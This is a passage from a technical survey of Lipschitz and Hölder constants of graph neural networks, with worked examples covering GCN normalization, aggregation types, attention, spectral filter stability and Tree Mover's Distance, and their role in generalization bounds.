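# Lipschitz and Hölder constants of graph neural networks and their link to generalization

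## Background: graph neural networks, Lipschitz and Hölder conditions, and the generalization gap

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph with a feature vector on each node and updates each node's features using those of its neighbours. People use GNNs to predict molecular properties, classify documents by their citations and recommend products. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its argument, and a Hölder condition is a weaker bound of the same kind. Such constants appear in many upper bounds on the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on unseen data. The phrase "Lipschitz constant of a GNN" is ambiguous because the output depends on the node features, the graph and the trained weights, and each of these has its own constant.

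### Graphs, message passing and the GCN

A graph has n nodes, and edges join some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row v and column w if an edge joins nodes v and w, and a 0 otherwise. Each node also has a feature vector, and these vectors are the rows of the feature matrix X. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In Cora, a citation network used as a standard benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each feature vector has 1,433 entries describing the words in the document.

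Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models share one form, now known as message passing. In each layer every node aggregates its neighbours' vectors and then updates its own:

m_v = sum of M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) over all neighbours w of v

h_v′ = U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the current vector of node v, initially its feature vector, and e_vw holds any features of the edge. The message function M and the update function U are usually small neural networks or matrix multiplications, and training fits them to the data. A sum is the same in any order, so the result does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. After k layers, a node's vector depends on everything within k steps of it and nothing further away.

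The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the simplest widely used case, and most of the theory starts from it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced its layer:

H′ = σ(ÃHW)

The rows of H are the current node vectors, W is a matrix of trainable weights, and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The normalized adjacency matrix Ã comes from A in two steps. One adds a self-loop to every node, so that a node keeps some of its own information, and then divides each entry by the square roots of its two nodes' degrees, self-loops counted. Node v therefore receives from each neighbour w the vector h_w divided by √(d_v d_w). (Kipf and Welling themselves write Ã for the matrix before the division and Â for the one after it. The usage with Ã for the normalized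 matrix is that of Tang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*.)

Kipf and Welling first derived a matrix by normalizing A and then adding the self-loops. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so multiplying by it repeatedly in a deep network can make the activations or gradients grow until training becomes unstable. Adding the self-loops before normalizing lowers the largest eigenvalue to 1.

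A GNN can make predictions for individual nodes or for whole graphs. In node-level prediction, a final classifier acts on each node's vector, for instance to assign one of seven subjects to each document in Cora. Graph-level prediction also needs a readout, which combines all the node vectors into a single vector by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, used graph-level prediction to predict 13 physical properties of each molecule in QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small molecules.

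### Lipschitz and Hölder conditions

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L. For functions of vectors or matrices a norm takes the place of the absolute value. Finding the smallest L for a neural network is rarely feasible, so theorems supply some L that works, and papers often call that number the Lipschitz constant too. For proving a bound this does no harm. As a measurement it can mislead, since a huge L may come from a loose estimate and say little about the network.

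Hölder continuity relaxes the condition to

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^β, with β between 0 and 1.

At β = 1, the Hölder condition is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller exponent allows larger changes in output over short distances. With C = 1 and β = 1/2, changing the input by 0.0001 can change the output by up to 0.01, a hundred times as much. The standard example of a function that is Hölder but not Lipschitz continuous is √x near 0. Its average slope between 0 and h is 1/√h, which is 10 at h = 0.01 and 1,000 at h = 0.000001, so no Lipschitz constant L is large enough. But √x and √y never differ by more than √|x − y|, so the function is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2. On a bounded region, every Lipschitz function is also Hölder continuous. This does not hold over unlimited distances, because a linear function eventually exceeds any constant multiple of a square root.

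Hölder smoothness is a condition on the gradient. A function is Hölder smooth with exponent α if

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ P · ‖x − y‖^α.

The function |x| shows why the gradient needs its own condition. It has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so its gradient is not Hölder continuous for any positive exponent α. The same is true of ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient of |x|^1.5 is 1.5·√|x| with the sign of x, which is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2 but not Lipschitz. The exponent 1/2 therefore applies both to √x itself and to the gradient of |x|^1.5, although √x is infinitely steep at zero and |x|^1.5 is flat there. When a theorem uses the phrase "Hölder with exponent 1/2", the reader has to check whether it refers to the function or to its gradient.

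The gradient version is more common in machine learning, because training follows gradients. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a family of loss functions that covers the exponents from 0 to 1. If the loss is the distance between prediction and truth raised to a power q between 1 and 2, its gradient is Hölder continuous with exponent q − 1. Squared error (q = 2) has exponent 1, the case usually called "smooth". Absolute error (q = 1) has exponent 0, which allows the gradient to jump by a limited amount. Tang and Liu put the same kind of condition on the activation function. ReLU violates it, so they use a slightly rounded version instead.

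A function can be smooth in this sense without being Lipschitz. The slope of squared error grows without limit, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite when the weights are unbounded, as Lei and Ying point out. Many theorems therefore assume that the weights lie in a ball. Tang and Liu, for example, consider only weights within a distance r of their initial values.

For a matrix M, the Lipschitz constant of the map x → Mx depends on how vectors are measured. With Euclidean length, it is the spectral norm of M, its largest singular value. With the largest absolute entry, it is the infinity norm, the largest sum of absolute values along any row. The choice matters for graphs. In a star graph whose centre has 100 neighbours with no other edges, the spectral norm of Ã is 1, as it is for every undirected graph. But the infinity norm is about 7, the sum of the centre's row, and it grows roughly as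 the square root of the number of neighbours.

*Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) lists a common alternative normalization that divides each row by its node's degree, so that every node takes a plain average over its neighbourhood. The infinity norm is then exactly 1, but the spectral norm on the same star is large, about 5. A claim that aggregation "does not amplify" differences is therefore incomplete without both the normalization and the norm.

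### Features, graph or weights

A GNN's output is a function f(X, A, w), where w is the vector of all its weights. The function has a separate Lipschitz or Hölder constant for each argument, defined by varying that argument while holding the other two fixed.

The constant with respect to the node features limits how far the predictions can move if someone measures a node's attributes slightly wrongly or alters them on purpose.

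The constant with respect to the graph bounds how much predictions can differ between similar graphs, such as two molecules that differ by one bond. It requires a distance between graphs, which is harder to define than a distance between vectors because the atoms of the same molecule can be numbered in many ways. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives such a constant for ReLU networks in which each node takes the maximum over its neighbours' messages. This constant depends on the spectral norms of the weight matrices and the number of layers, but not on the size or shape of the graph.

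The constant with respect to the weights is used to study training. It limits how much the loss changes when an optimization step, or a different random choice of training examples, moves the weights slightly. Tang and Liu compute a constant of this type, which they call a Lipschitz continuity constant, for several popular GNNs. Their inequality compares the losses of two weight vectors w and w′ on the same node of the same graph, so the constant does not measure robustness to altered features or edges.

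A small constant in one argument does not imply a small constant in another. For example, if two nodes with features 1,000 and −1,000 are joined by an edge, a one-layer GCN with a single weight w = 0.01 and no activation function outputs 0 at both nodes, because every entry of Ã is 1/2 and the features cancel. The outputs would be 0 for any other weight too, so the constant in the weight is zero at these features. The constant in the features is also small, at 0.01. Deleting the edge changes the outputs to 10 and −10, a large jump for the smallest possible change to the graph. The constant in the features is still 0.01, but the constant in the weight rises from zero to about 1,414.

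The example also shows that, because a layer multiplies features by weights, its constant in the features depends on the size of the weights, and its constant in the weights depends on the size of the features. Tang and Liu therefore have to assume a fixed bound on the length of every feature vector, since otherwise no constant in the weights would exist.

### The generalization gap

For graph-level prediction the definition is the usual one in statistics. The training data are N graphs with labels, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and future graphs come from the same distribution. This is the inductive setting. With ℓ for the loss, the generalization gap of a trained network f is

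| average of ℓ(f(G), y) over the N training graphs − expected value of ℓ(f(G), y) over the distribution |.

Training chooses f to fit the same graphs on which the first average is taken. Elementary results on averages of independent quantities would show that the gap is small for large N if f were fixed before anyone looked at the data, but they don't apply directly when f depends on the data, as Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*. One common remedy is to bound the gap simultaneously for all the networks that training could have produced.

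Node-level prediction usually involves a single graph, whose nodes are not independent samples. Message passing mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours, so the predictions for a training node and a test node can depend on the same data. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) cites this dependence as the reason to prefer the transductive setting, in which the graph is fixed, all nodes and features are visible during training, and only some labels are hidden. If m nodes have known labels and u do not, the generalization gap is |R_m − R_u|, where R_m and R_u are the average losses on the labelled and unlabelled nodes.

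El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, define the probability model behind this. The points and their labels are fixed, and only the choice of the m training points is random, with every subset of size m equally likely. A guarantee "with high probability" therefore holds for most choices of labelled nodes in this one graph. It does not cover documents added to the citation network later. The benchmarks fit the model only approximately, because Kipf and Welling train on exactly 20 labels per class (140 labelled nodes on Cora), and a uniform draw would rarely give every class the same number.

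Ayday and colleagues, among others, compare R_m with the average loss over all nodes. That average includes the training nodes, so the resulting gap is |R_m − R_u| multiplied by u/(m + u). On Cora, with 2,568 of 2,708 nodes unlabelled, this factor is 0.95 and hardly matters. With half of the labels known it is 0.5, so two bounds that look alike may differ by a factor of two only because they define the gap differently.

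The remaining case is training on the nodes of one graph and making predictions for the nodes of another. Several papers divide the graph into neighbourhoods and treat these as independent samples. Tang and Liu object that nobody trains GNNs that way. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, call independence a strong assumption and find no consensus on a framework. They consider random graphs of growing size and require a GNN's expected error to converge to a limit, which then serves as the true error.

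In any of these settings, a network can have a small generalization gap and still be useless. If all the weights are zero, the output never changes, so the constants in the features and in the graph are both zero. The training error is then a fair estimate of the test error, but both errors are high.

### Covering numbers

The covering number of a space is the fewest balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Five intervals of radius 0.1 cover the interval from 0 to 1. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, covering a unit square takes 25 balls of that radius, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes 9,765,625. An unbounded space such as the real line has no finite covering number. The points of the space may be weight vectors, in which case each ball groups similar networks, or graphs, in which case each ball groups similar inputs.

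Lipschitz constants and covering numbers together reduce infinitely many checks to finitely many, because nearby inputs or nearby weights give nearby losses. Suppose that the loss has Lipschitz constant 2 in the weights and that 1,000 balls of radius 0.01 cover all the weights training could reach. Each possible network then lies within 0.01 of the centre of some ball, so checking the 1,000 centres gives the loss of every network on any example to within 0.02. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument for GCNs, first showing that weights at most ε apart give outputs that differ by at most a constant times ε. The version for inputs divides the graphs into cells, so that the loss on a training graph approximates the loss on every unseen graph in its cell with a similar label. A Hölder condition also suffices, but it requires smaller balls for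 the same error. With exponent 1/2 and the same constant 2, balls of radius 0.01 only guarantee an error of at most 0.2. Reducing that to 0.02 requires balls of radius 0.0001, and covering the weights then takes vastly more of them.

For inputs, the hard part is choosing the distance. Vasileiou and colleagues note that the two requirements conflict. A finite covering number needs the graphs to lie close together, while a finite Lipschitz constant needs graphs with different outputs to lie far enough apart. Shrinking every distance tenfold reduces the number of balls needed to cover the graphs but multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, so rescaling doesn't help. A useful distance has to be small exactly when the network treats two graphs alike.

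## Response to changes in node features

### The product bound for a GCN

Keep the graph and the weights fixed, and let X and X′ be two feature matrices for the same nodes. The Frobenius norm ‖X − X′‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, measures the distance between them. A GCN layer turns a matrix H of node vectors into σ(ÃHW). If the activation σ has Lipschitz constant 1, as ReLU does, then

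‖σ(ÃHW) − σ(ÃH′W)‖_F ≤ ‖Ã(H − H′)W‖_F ≤ ‖Ã‖₂ · ‖W‖₂ · ‖H − H′‖_F.

The activation can only shrink the difference between two entries, and multiplying by a matrix on either side stretches the Frobenius norm by at most that matrix's spectral norm. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the factors multiply. For L layers,

‖f(X) − f(X′)‖_F ≤ ‖Ã‖₂^L · ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂ · ‖X − X′‖_F.

Since ‖Ã‖₂ = 1 for every undirected graph, the bound depends only on the weights. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) bounds the same one-layer step using the Frobenius norms of the graph matrix and the weights. This bound is valid but looser, and it can grow with the number of nodes. For example, for n isolated nodes, Ã is the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is √n.

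For example, in a star graph with one centre and four leaves, adding self-loops gives the centre degree 5 and each leaf degree 2. Ã then contains 1/5 for the centre, 1/2 for each leaf and 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 for each edge, and its spectral norm is 1. Plain summation over a node and its neighbours uses A + I, which has spectral norm 3. If the weight matrices have spectral norm 1, two layers can amplify a feature change by a factor of at most 1 with Ã and at most 9 with A + I.

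Some feature changes reach these limits. Suppose each node has one positive feature and all weights equal 1. Every ReLU input is then positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Ã preserves a change proportional to √5 at the centre and √2 at each leaf, while A + I triples a change of 2 at the centre and 1 at each leaf. Most other changes shrink under Ã. If one leaf's feature rises and another's falls by the same amount, Ã halves the change, so a quarter of it remains after two layers.

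When nodes have several features, reaching the product bound also requires W₁ to map the direction it stretches most to the direction W₂ stretches most, and so on through the network. ReLU usually prevents this. An example is a two-layer GCN on the star with one input feature per node and no activation after the last layer. Let z be a node's value after the first aggregation, let W₁ produce the two hidden features z and −z, and let W₂ subtract the second from the first. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Without the ReLU between the layers, the network would compute 2Ã²X and reach that bound. With the ReLU, the network computes Ã²X because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is too large because it counts both hidden features, although at most one is nonzero at a node for any given input.

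### Sum, mean and maximum

The Frobenius norm combines the changes at all nodes. For a prediction at one particular node, the largest change at any node is a more natural measure. With one feature per node, the relevant constant is then the infinity norm of the aggregation matrix. For Ã on the star, this norm is the centre's row sum, 1/5 + 4/√10 ≈ 1.465. If all five features rise by 0.1, the centre's aggregated value rises by about 0.146.

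The degrees alone give a bound on this norm. Node v has d_v nonzero entries in its row, and each is at most 1/√(d_v d_min), where d_min is the smallest degree, so the row sums to at most √(d_v/d_min). On the star this gives √(5/2) ≈ 1.581. *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) uses only 1/√d ≤ 1, which gives a looser bound of √5 ≈ 2.236 here.

The following constants are for one round of aggregation on the star, with each node included in its own neighbourhood.

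| Aggregation | Euclidean norm over all nodes | Largest change at any node |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (Ã) | 1 | 1.465 |
| Sum (A + I) | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 1.177 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2.236 | 1 |
| Sum divided by the number of nodes | 0.6 | 1 |

In the Euclidean norm, the GCN has the smallest Lipschitz constant, followed by the mean, the maximum and plain summation. By the largest change at any node, the mean and the maximum tie for the smallest constant, followed by the GCN and then summation. The maximum ranks differently in the two norms because the Euclidean norm combines the changes at all nodes. If the centre has the largest feature, all five nodes output that value, so raising it by 1 raises each output by 1. The Euclidean length of that change is √5, although no single output has changed by more than 1. The Euclidean column suits an attacker with a fixed total budget, and the other column suits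 measurement errors of limited size at every node.

A readout that sums the vectors of n nodes has Lipschitz constant √n in the Euclidean norm, and one that averages them has constant 1/√n. If the change in the node vectors is instead measured by the largest change at any node, the constants are n for the sum and 1 for the average. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) uses the √n constant in a separate step after its message-passing bound, for the output layer that takes the final node vectors of the whole graph as input.

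Multiplying infinity norms layer by layer overstates the growth. For two GCN layers on the star, the product is 1.465² ≈ 2.146, but the infinity norm of Ã² is only 1.325. At any depth L, the entry of Ã^L for nodes v and w is the corresponding entry for L rounds of plain averaging, multiplied by √(d_v/d_w). The infinity norm of Ã^L is therefore at most √(d_max/d_min), which is 1.581 on the star.

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, take advantage of this by keeping the powers of Ã together. Their bound multiplies the infinity norms of the weight matrices by the largest total weight of "normalized walks" from any node, where a walk's weight is the product of the entries of Ã along it. It bounds the probability that a feature perturbation of limited size moves the output by more than a chosen threshold, so it is vacuous once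 it exceeds 1. They conclude that sparse graphs are more robust because a perturbation has fewer walks along which to spread, but with this normalization that is not true in general. If all nodes have the same degree, the weights of the walks from each node sum to exactly 1 at every length, whether each node has two neighbours or two thousand. Density by itself therefore does not raise the bound, though unequal degrees do.

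Abbahaddou and colleagues also analyse the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums neighbours' features without normalizing by degree. Their GIN bound contains the term BLΔ + ε, where B bounds the features, L is the number of layers, Δ is the maximum degree and ε is the size of the perturbation. This term stays positive when ε is zero, even though unchanged features give an unchanged output. The bound therefore limits how far outputs can spread on bounded inputs but does not give a Lipschitz constant.

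### Constants for graphs of every size

Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, give a constant in the features that holds for all graphs at once. In their layers each node multiplies its own vector by a matrix W_self and its neighbours' aggregate by a matrix W_agg, adds the two and applies ReLU. If no node's vector has changed by more than e in any coordinate, an average, maximum or minimum of such vectors has not changed by more than e either. A layer therefore multiplies the largest change by at most

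‖W_self‖_∞ + c · ‖W_agg‖_∞,

with c = 1 for the mean, the maximum, the minimum and the sum divided by the number of nodes. For the plain sum, c is the maximum degree. Averaging over nodes at the end adds nothing, so the constant of the whole network is the product of these factors and the norm of the final linear map.

Suppose a network has three layers with ‖W_self‖_∞ = ‖W_agg‖_∞ = 1/2 and a final map of norm 1. With mean aggregation, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 on graphs of any size. With plain summation, the constant is 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 on a star with four leaves and about 129,000 on a star with 100 leaves. Nerem and colleagues do not list the GCN. In their norm, its factor c can be as large as √(d_max/d_min), which is unbounded over all graphs.

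Nerem and colleagues need the constant because they give each node random features, which help a GNN distinguish nodes that would otherwise look identical. If L is the constant, rounding that changes each feature by at most δ changes the output by at most Lδ, whatever the size of the graph. In one experiment, they rounded each coordinate to one of two values without retraining. Accuracy on EXP, a benchmark of logical formulas written as graphs, went from 98.68% to 98.62%. On the task of finding nodes that belong to triangles, in graphs five times larger than the training graphs, the area under the ROC curve fell from 93.98% to 93.35%. Most worst-case constants would allow such coarse rounding to do far more damage. The size-independent constant also has a drawback, since Nerem and colleagues prove that networks of this kind cannot approximate every bounded function of graphs to the same accuracy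 at all sizes.

### Attention

In an attention layer, each node computes a score for every neighbour. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the node takes the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. If the weights were fixed, this average would change by no more than the largest change in a neighbour's vector. But the weights also depend on the features, so the average can change by more.

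Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention, in which the score is a product of two transformed node vectors, has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Their argument works on the star. Let the centre have feature 0, two leaves have feature t and two have −t, and let the centre give each node j (itself included) the score x_centre · x_j. All scores are 0, so each node gets weight 1/5 and the centre's output is 0. Now move the centre's feature slightly above 0. The leaves with feature t gain weight, those with −t lose it, and the output rises at the rate

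(variance of the five features) + 1/5 = 0.8t² + 0.2.

The rate is 1 at t = 1, 80.2 at t = 10, and about 8,000 at t = 100, and no finite L bounds it for every t.

Graph attention networks (GAT) use scores that grow only linearly with the features. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) bounds the derivative of an attention layer by two terms, one measuring how unevenly the weights are spread and the other containing the length of the longest input vector. The length term is unbounded even with linear scores, and a small example shows that the derivative can be too. If two neighbours have the vectors (0, t) and (0, −t) and the score is the first coordinate, raising the first coordinate of the (0, t) neighbour by a small δ moves the output's second coordinate from 0 to about tδ/2. With t = 100, a change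 of 0.01 in one feature moves the output by about 0.5.

Bounding the inputs restores a finite constant, because a continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on any closed ball. Kim and colleagues point out that the constant then depends on the range of the inputs, and in the star example it grows with the square of that range. The number of nodes also matters. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that for n vectors in a fixed bounded set, the constant is at most a multiple of √n. It also shows that this rate is tight for moderate n, and that a bound independent of n is smaller when n is very large.

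On a graph, each node attends only to its neighbours. *SAG-Sep* (2026) uses this to replace √n with the square root of the maximum degree in its bound. For a million nodes of degree at most 10, this factor falls from 1,000 to about 3.2. However, the bound is also quadratic in the spectral norm of the whole feature matrix, which can grow with the number of nodes. If each of n nodes has the single feature 1, that norm is √n and its square is n.

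Another option is to change the scores. Kim and colleagues use the negative squared distance between node vectors, with the same transformation applied to both. The resulting layer is Lipschitz on all inputs, with a constant that grows like √n · log n in the Euclidean norm but only like log n in the infinity norm. Dasoulas and colleagues divide linear scores by the length of the longest input vector and by the norm of the scoring matrix. The layer's constant is then at most about 5.5 if the layer has no more outputs than inputs.

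### Estimating the constant

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and that for three-layer networks even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that computing the exact constant stays hard when all output weights equal 1, which makes the network convex and easy to minimize. These results also apply to GCNs because on a graph with a single node, Ã is the number 1 and a GCN is an ordinary network.

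In practice, people therefore compute bounds. The product of norms is the easiest upper bound to compute, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound". Virmaux and Scaman improved on it by estimating how well the strongest directions of successive layers line up. Their values were up to eight times smaller, but still extremely large for big image networks. A loose upper bound can still be useful. The theorem on learning from finitely many graphs in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* depends on a computable upper bound, which the paper calls a certificate. Training can penalize a certificate even when nobody can compute the true constant.

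Semidefinite programming usually gives tighter upper bounds. The best-known version is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews. Compare two inputs, and let p be the resulting change in what enters a hidden unit and q the change in what leaves it. The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so q(p − q) ≥ 0. The program gives each unit's inequality a nonnegative multiplier and looks for the smallest γ for which the weighted inequalities together imply

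‖output change‖² ≤ γ · ‖input change‖².

Then √γ is a valid upper bound. On the two-layer star network with hidden features z and −z, it is again 2, no better than the product, because each unit has its own inequality and the program allows both units to be active at once. If the features are known to be positive, z is always active and −z never is, so their slopes are exactly 1 and 0, and the bound drops to the true value of 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses separate slope limits for each unit in this way, and splits the large program into smaller ones to save time.

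Another remedy is to add inequalities that link different units. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) uses them to lower the semidefinite bound for a small two-layer network from 1.2528 to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the Lipschitz constant is known to four decimal places.

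That precision isn't feasible for a large GNN. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method that runs in polynomial time, but reports that it has severe difficulties with deep and wide networks. A GCN on a fixed graph is a very wide network, since every feature of every node is a separate input. Cora has 2,708 × 1,433 inputs, or nearly 3.9 million.

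Sampling scales better but produces lower bounds. The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable network is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs, so the norm at any one input is a lower bound. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) applies this to two GNN-based models pretrained on many graphs, AnyGraph and GFT. At each input it tries 30 random directions and keeps the largest ratio of output change to input change, then repeats this at ten nearby points per dataset. The estimate is about 4.4 for AnyGraph and about 20 for GFT. The estimate does not grow with graph size; AnyGraph's is 3.97 on a graph of 144,000 nodes, lower than on the much smaller Cora.

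Random directions can give similar estimates that all miss the largest response. The small spread of these estimates therefore does not show that they are tight, although the paper takes it as a sign that they are. For example, one GCN layer on the star with 1,000 features per node, an identity weight matrix and no activation has a constant of 1. A random direction mixes the strong and weak directions of Ã, and almost every one gives a ratio close to 0.61. The best of 30 would be about 0.62, with hardly any variation between repetitions. Power iteration, which applies the matrix repeatedly so that the strongest direction comes to dominate, would find the true value within a few steps. The figures of 4.4 and 20 are therefore evidence that typical perturbations have a moderate effect, but they cannot replace L in a generalization bound, which requires an upper bound.

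## Response to changes in the graph itself

### Changing edges on a fixed set of nodes

The simplest case is two graphs on the same numbered nodes, with normalized adjacency matrices Ã and Ã′ but the same features and weights. For one GCN layer whose activation σ has Lipschitz constant 1,

‖σ(ÃHW) − σ(Ã′HW)‖_F ≤ ‖Ã − Ã′‖₂ · ‖H‖_F · ‖W‖₂.

From the second layer on, the incoming node vectors differ too. Let D_l be the difference after layer l, and let H_(l−1) be the vectors that enter layer l in the first graph. Since ÃH − Ã′H′ = (Ã − Ã′)H + Ã′(H − H′), and Ã′ has spectral norm 1,

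D_l ≤ ‖W_l‖₂ · (D_(l−1) + ‖Ã − Ã′‖₂ · ‖H_(l−1)‖_F).

If σ(0) = 0, as for ReLU, the length of H_(l−1) is at most ‖X‖_F times the spectral norms of the earlier weight matrices. Every layer then contributes the same amount, and L layers give

‖f(Ã) − f(Ã′)‖_F ≤ L · ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂ · ‖X‖_F · ‖Ã − Ã′‖₂.

Apart from the weights, the bound grows only linearly with depth. With plain summation, each layer could also multiply the earlier differences by the spectral norm of A + I. That norm is 3 on the star with four leaves, so three layers would give a factor of 3 · 3² = 27 instead of 3.

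Because the bound contains the factor ‖X‖_F, the network has a Lipschitz constant with respect to the graph only if the features are bounded. The bound is exact in the earlier example of two joined nodes with features 1,000 and −1,000 and a weight of 0.01. Deleting the edge changes Ã by a matrix of spectral norm 1, so the bound is 0.01 × 1,414 ≈ 14.1, which equals the length of the output change.

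Changing a single edge has less effect where degrees are high. If every node has 100 neighbours, deleting one edge changes Ã by about 0.01 in spectral norm. Disconnecting one leaf from the star with four leaves changes it by about 0.66, mostly because the isolated leaf now keeps all of its own feature instead of half.

The matrix difference also depends on how the nodes are numbered. Renumbering a three-node path so that the middle node comes first instead of second leaves the graph the same but changes Ã by 0.60 in spectral norm, almost as much as in the star. The usual remedy is to minimize the difference over all renumberings of one graph.

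### Spectral filters

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, use such a minimum for layers that aggregate with a polynomial in a symmetric graph matrix S:

h(S) = h₀I + h₁S + h₂S² + …

If the features form an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, this filter multiplies them by h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …. A GCN layer uses S = Ã and h(λ) = λ. Changing the graph moves the eigenvalues, so the filter's stability depends on how fast h varies.

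Gama and colleagues consider relative changes, S′ = S + ES + SE for some small matrix E, in which strong connections may change more than weak ones. A filter is integral Lipschitz if

|λ · h′(λ)| ≤ C for all λ,

so h may be steep near zero but must flatten out at large eigenvalues. If also |h(λ)| ≤ 1 and E has spectral norm at most ε, their stability theorem bounds the difference between the filters on the two graphs by

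2C · (1 + δ√N) · ε

plus terms of order ε². Here N is the number of nodes, and δ measures how far the eigenvectors of E are from those of S. It is at most 8. A network with L layers of F features each multiplies the bound by L · F^(L−1). When E is close to a multiple of the identity, the factor containing √N disappears.

A small C limits how well a filter can discriminate between eigenvectors. Suppose that S has eigenvalues 99 and 100 and that a task requires telling their eigenvectors apart. The sharp filter h(λ) = max(0, 1 − |λ − 100|), which a polynomial can approximate, removes the first eigenvector and keeps the second. If every edge weight increases by 1%, the eigenvalues become 99.99 and 101, so the filter keeps 99% of the first eigenvector and removes the second. The filter has C = 101 and the increase corresponds to ε = 0.005, so the bound on the change in the filter is 2 × 101 ×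 0.005 = 1.01. The actual change is 1.

The smooth filter h(λ) = 1/(1 + λ) has C = 1/4 on nonnegative eigenvalues, and the same 1% increase changes its values by at most about 0.0025. But it multiplies the two eigenvectors by 0.0100 and 0.0099, so their responses are nearly indistinguishable. For any filter with constant C, |h(100) − h(99)| is at most C · ln(100/99) ≈ 0.01C, which is about 0.0025 when C = 1/4. Complete separation, a difference of 1, requires C ≥ 99.5. Rescaling the matrix doesn't help because only the ratio of the eigenvalues matters, so separating 0.99 from 1 requires the same C.

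Gama and colleagues argue that nonlinear activations avoid this trade-off. Applying ReLU to an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue produces a mixture that includes eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which a stable filter in the next layer can distinguish. In their experiment, GNNs predict users' ratings of *Star Wars* from a graph of 1,582 movies. Penalizing C during training made a GNN's output change less when they perturbed the graph, and did not reduce its accuracy. The average error was 0.83 rating points with the penalty and 0.84 without it. However, a purely linear filter also had an error of 0.84, so the task gives little evidence that the nonlinearity recovers anything a linear filter loses. The theoretical bounds were far above the measured changes; with 1,582 nodes, the factor 1 + δ√N alone can reach 319.

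### Tree Mover's Distance

Minimizing over renumberings still requires graphs of equal size, but two molecules rarely have the same number of atoms. One way around this is to compare the computation trees of their nodes. A node's computation tree of depth 1 is the node itself, and each further level consists of the neighbours of the nodes in the level above. A node's vector after L layers depends only on its tree of depth L + 1.

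Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, define the distance between two trees recursively, as the difference between the root features plus a weight w times the cost of the cheapest matching between the subtrees below the two roots:

TD(T, T′) = ‖x_root − x′_root‖ + w · (cheapest total TD between matched subtrees).

When two computation trees are compared and one root has fewer subtrees than the other, blank trees (single nodes with feature zero) make up the difference. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total distance over all ways of matching the computation trees of one graph with those of the other, again with blank trees for missing nodes.

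For example, we can compare a triangle with a path of three nodes, using feature 1 everywhere, w = 1 and trees of depth 2. The root has two children in the tree of each triangle node and of the path's middle node, but only one in the trees of the path's two ends. Matching the middle node with any triangle node adds 0 to the TMD, while matching each end adds |1 − 0| = 1 for the missing child. The TMD is therefore 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

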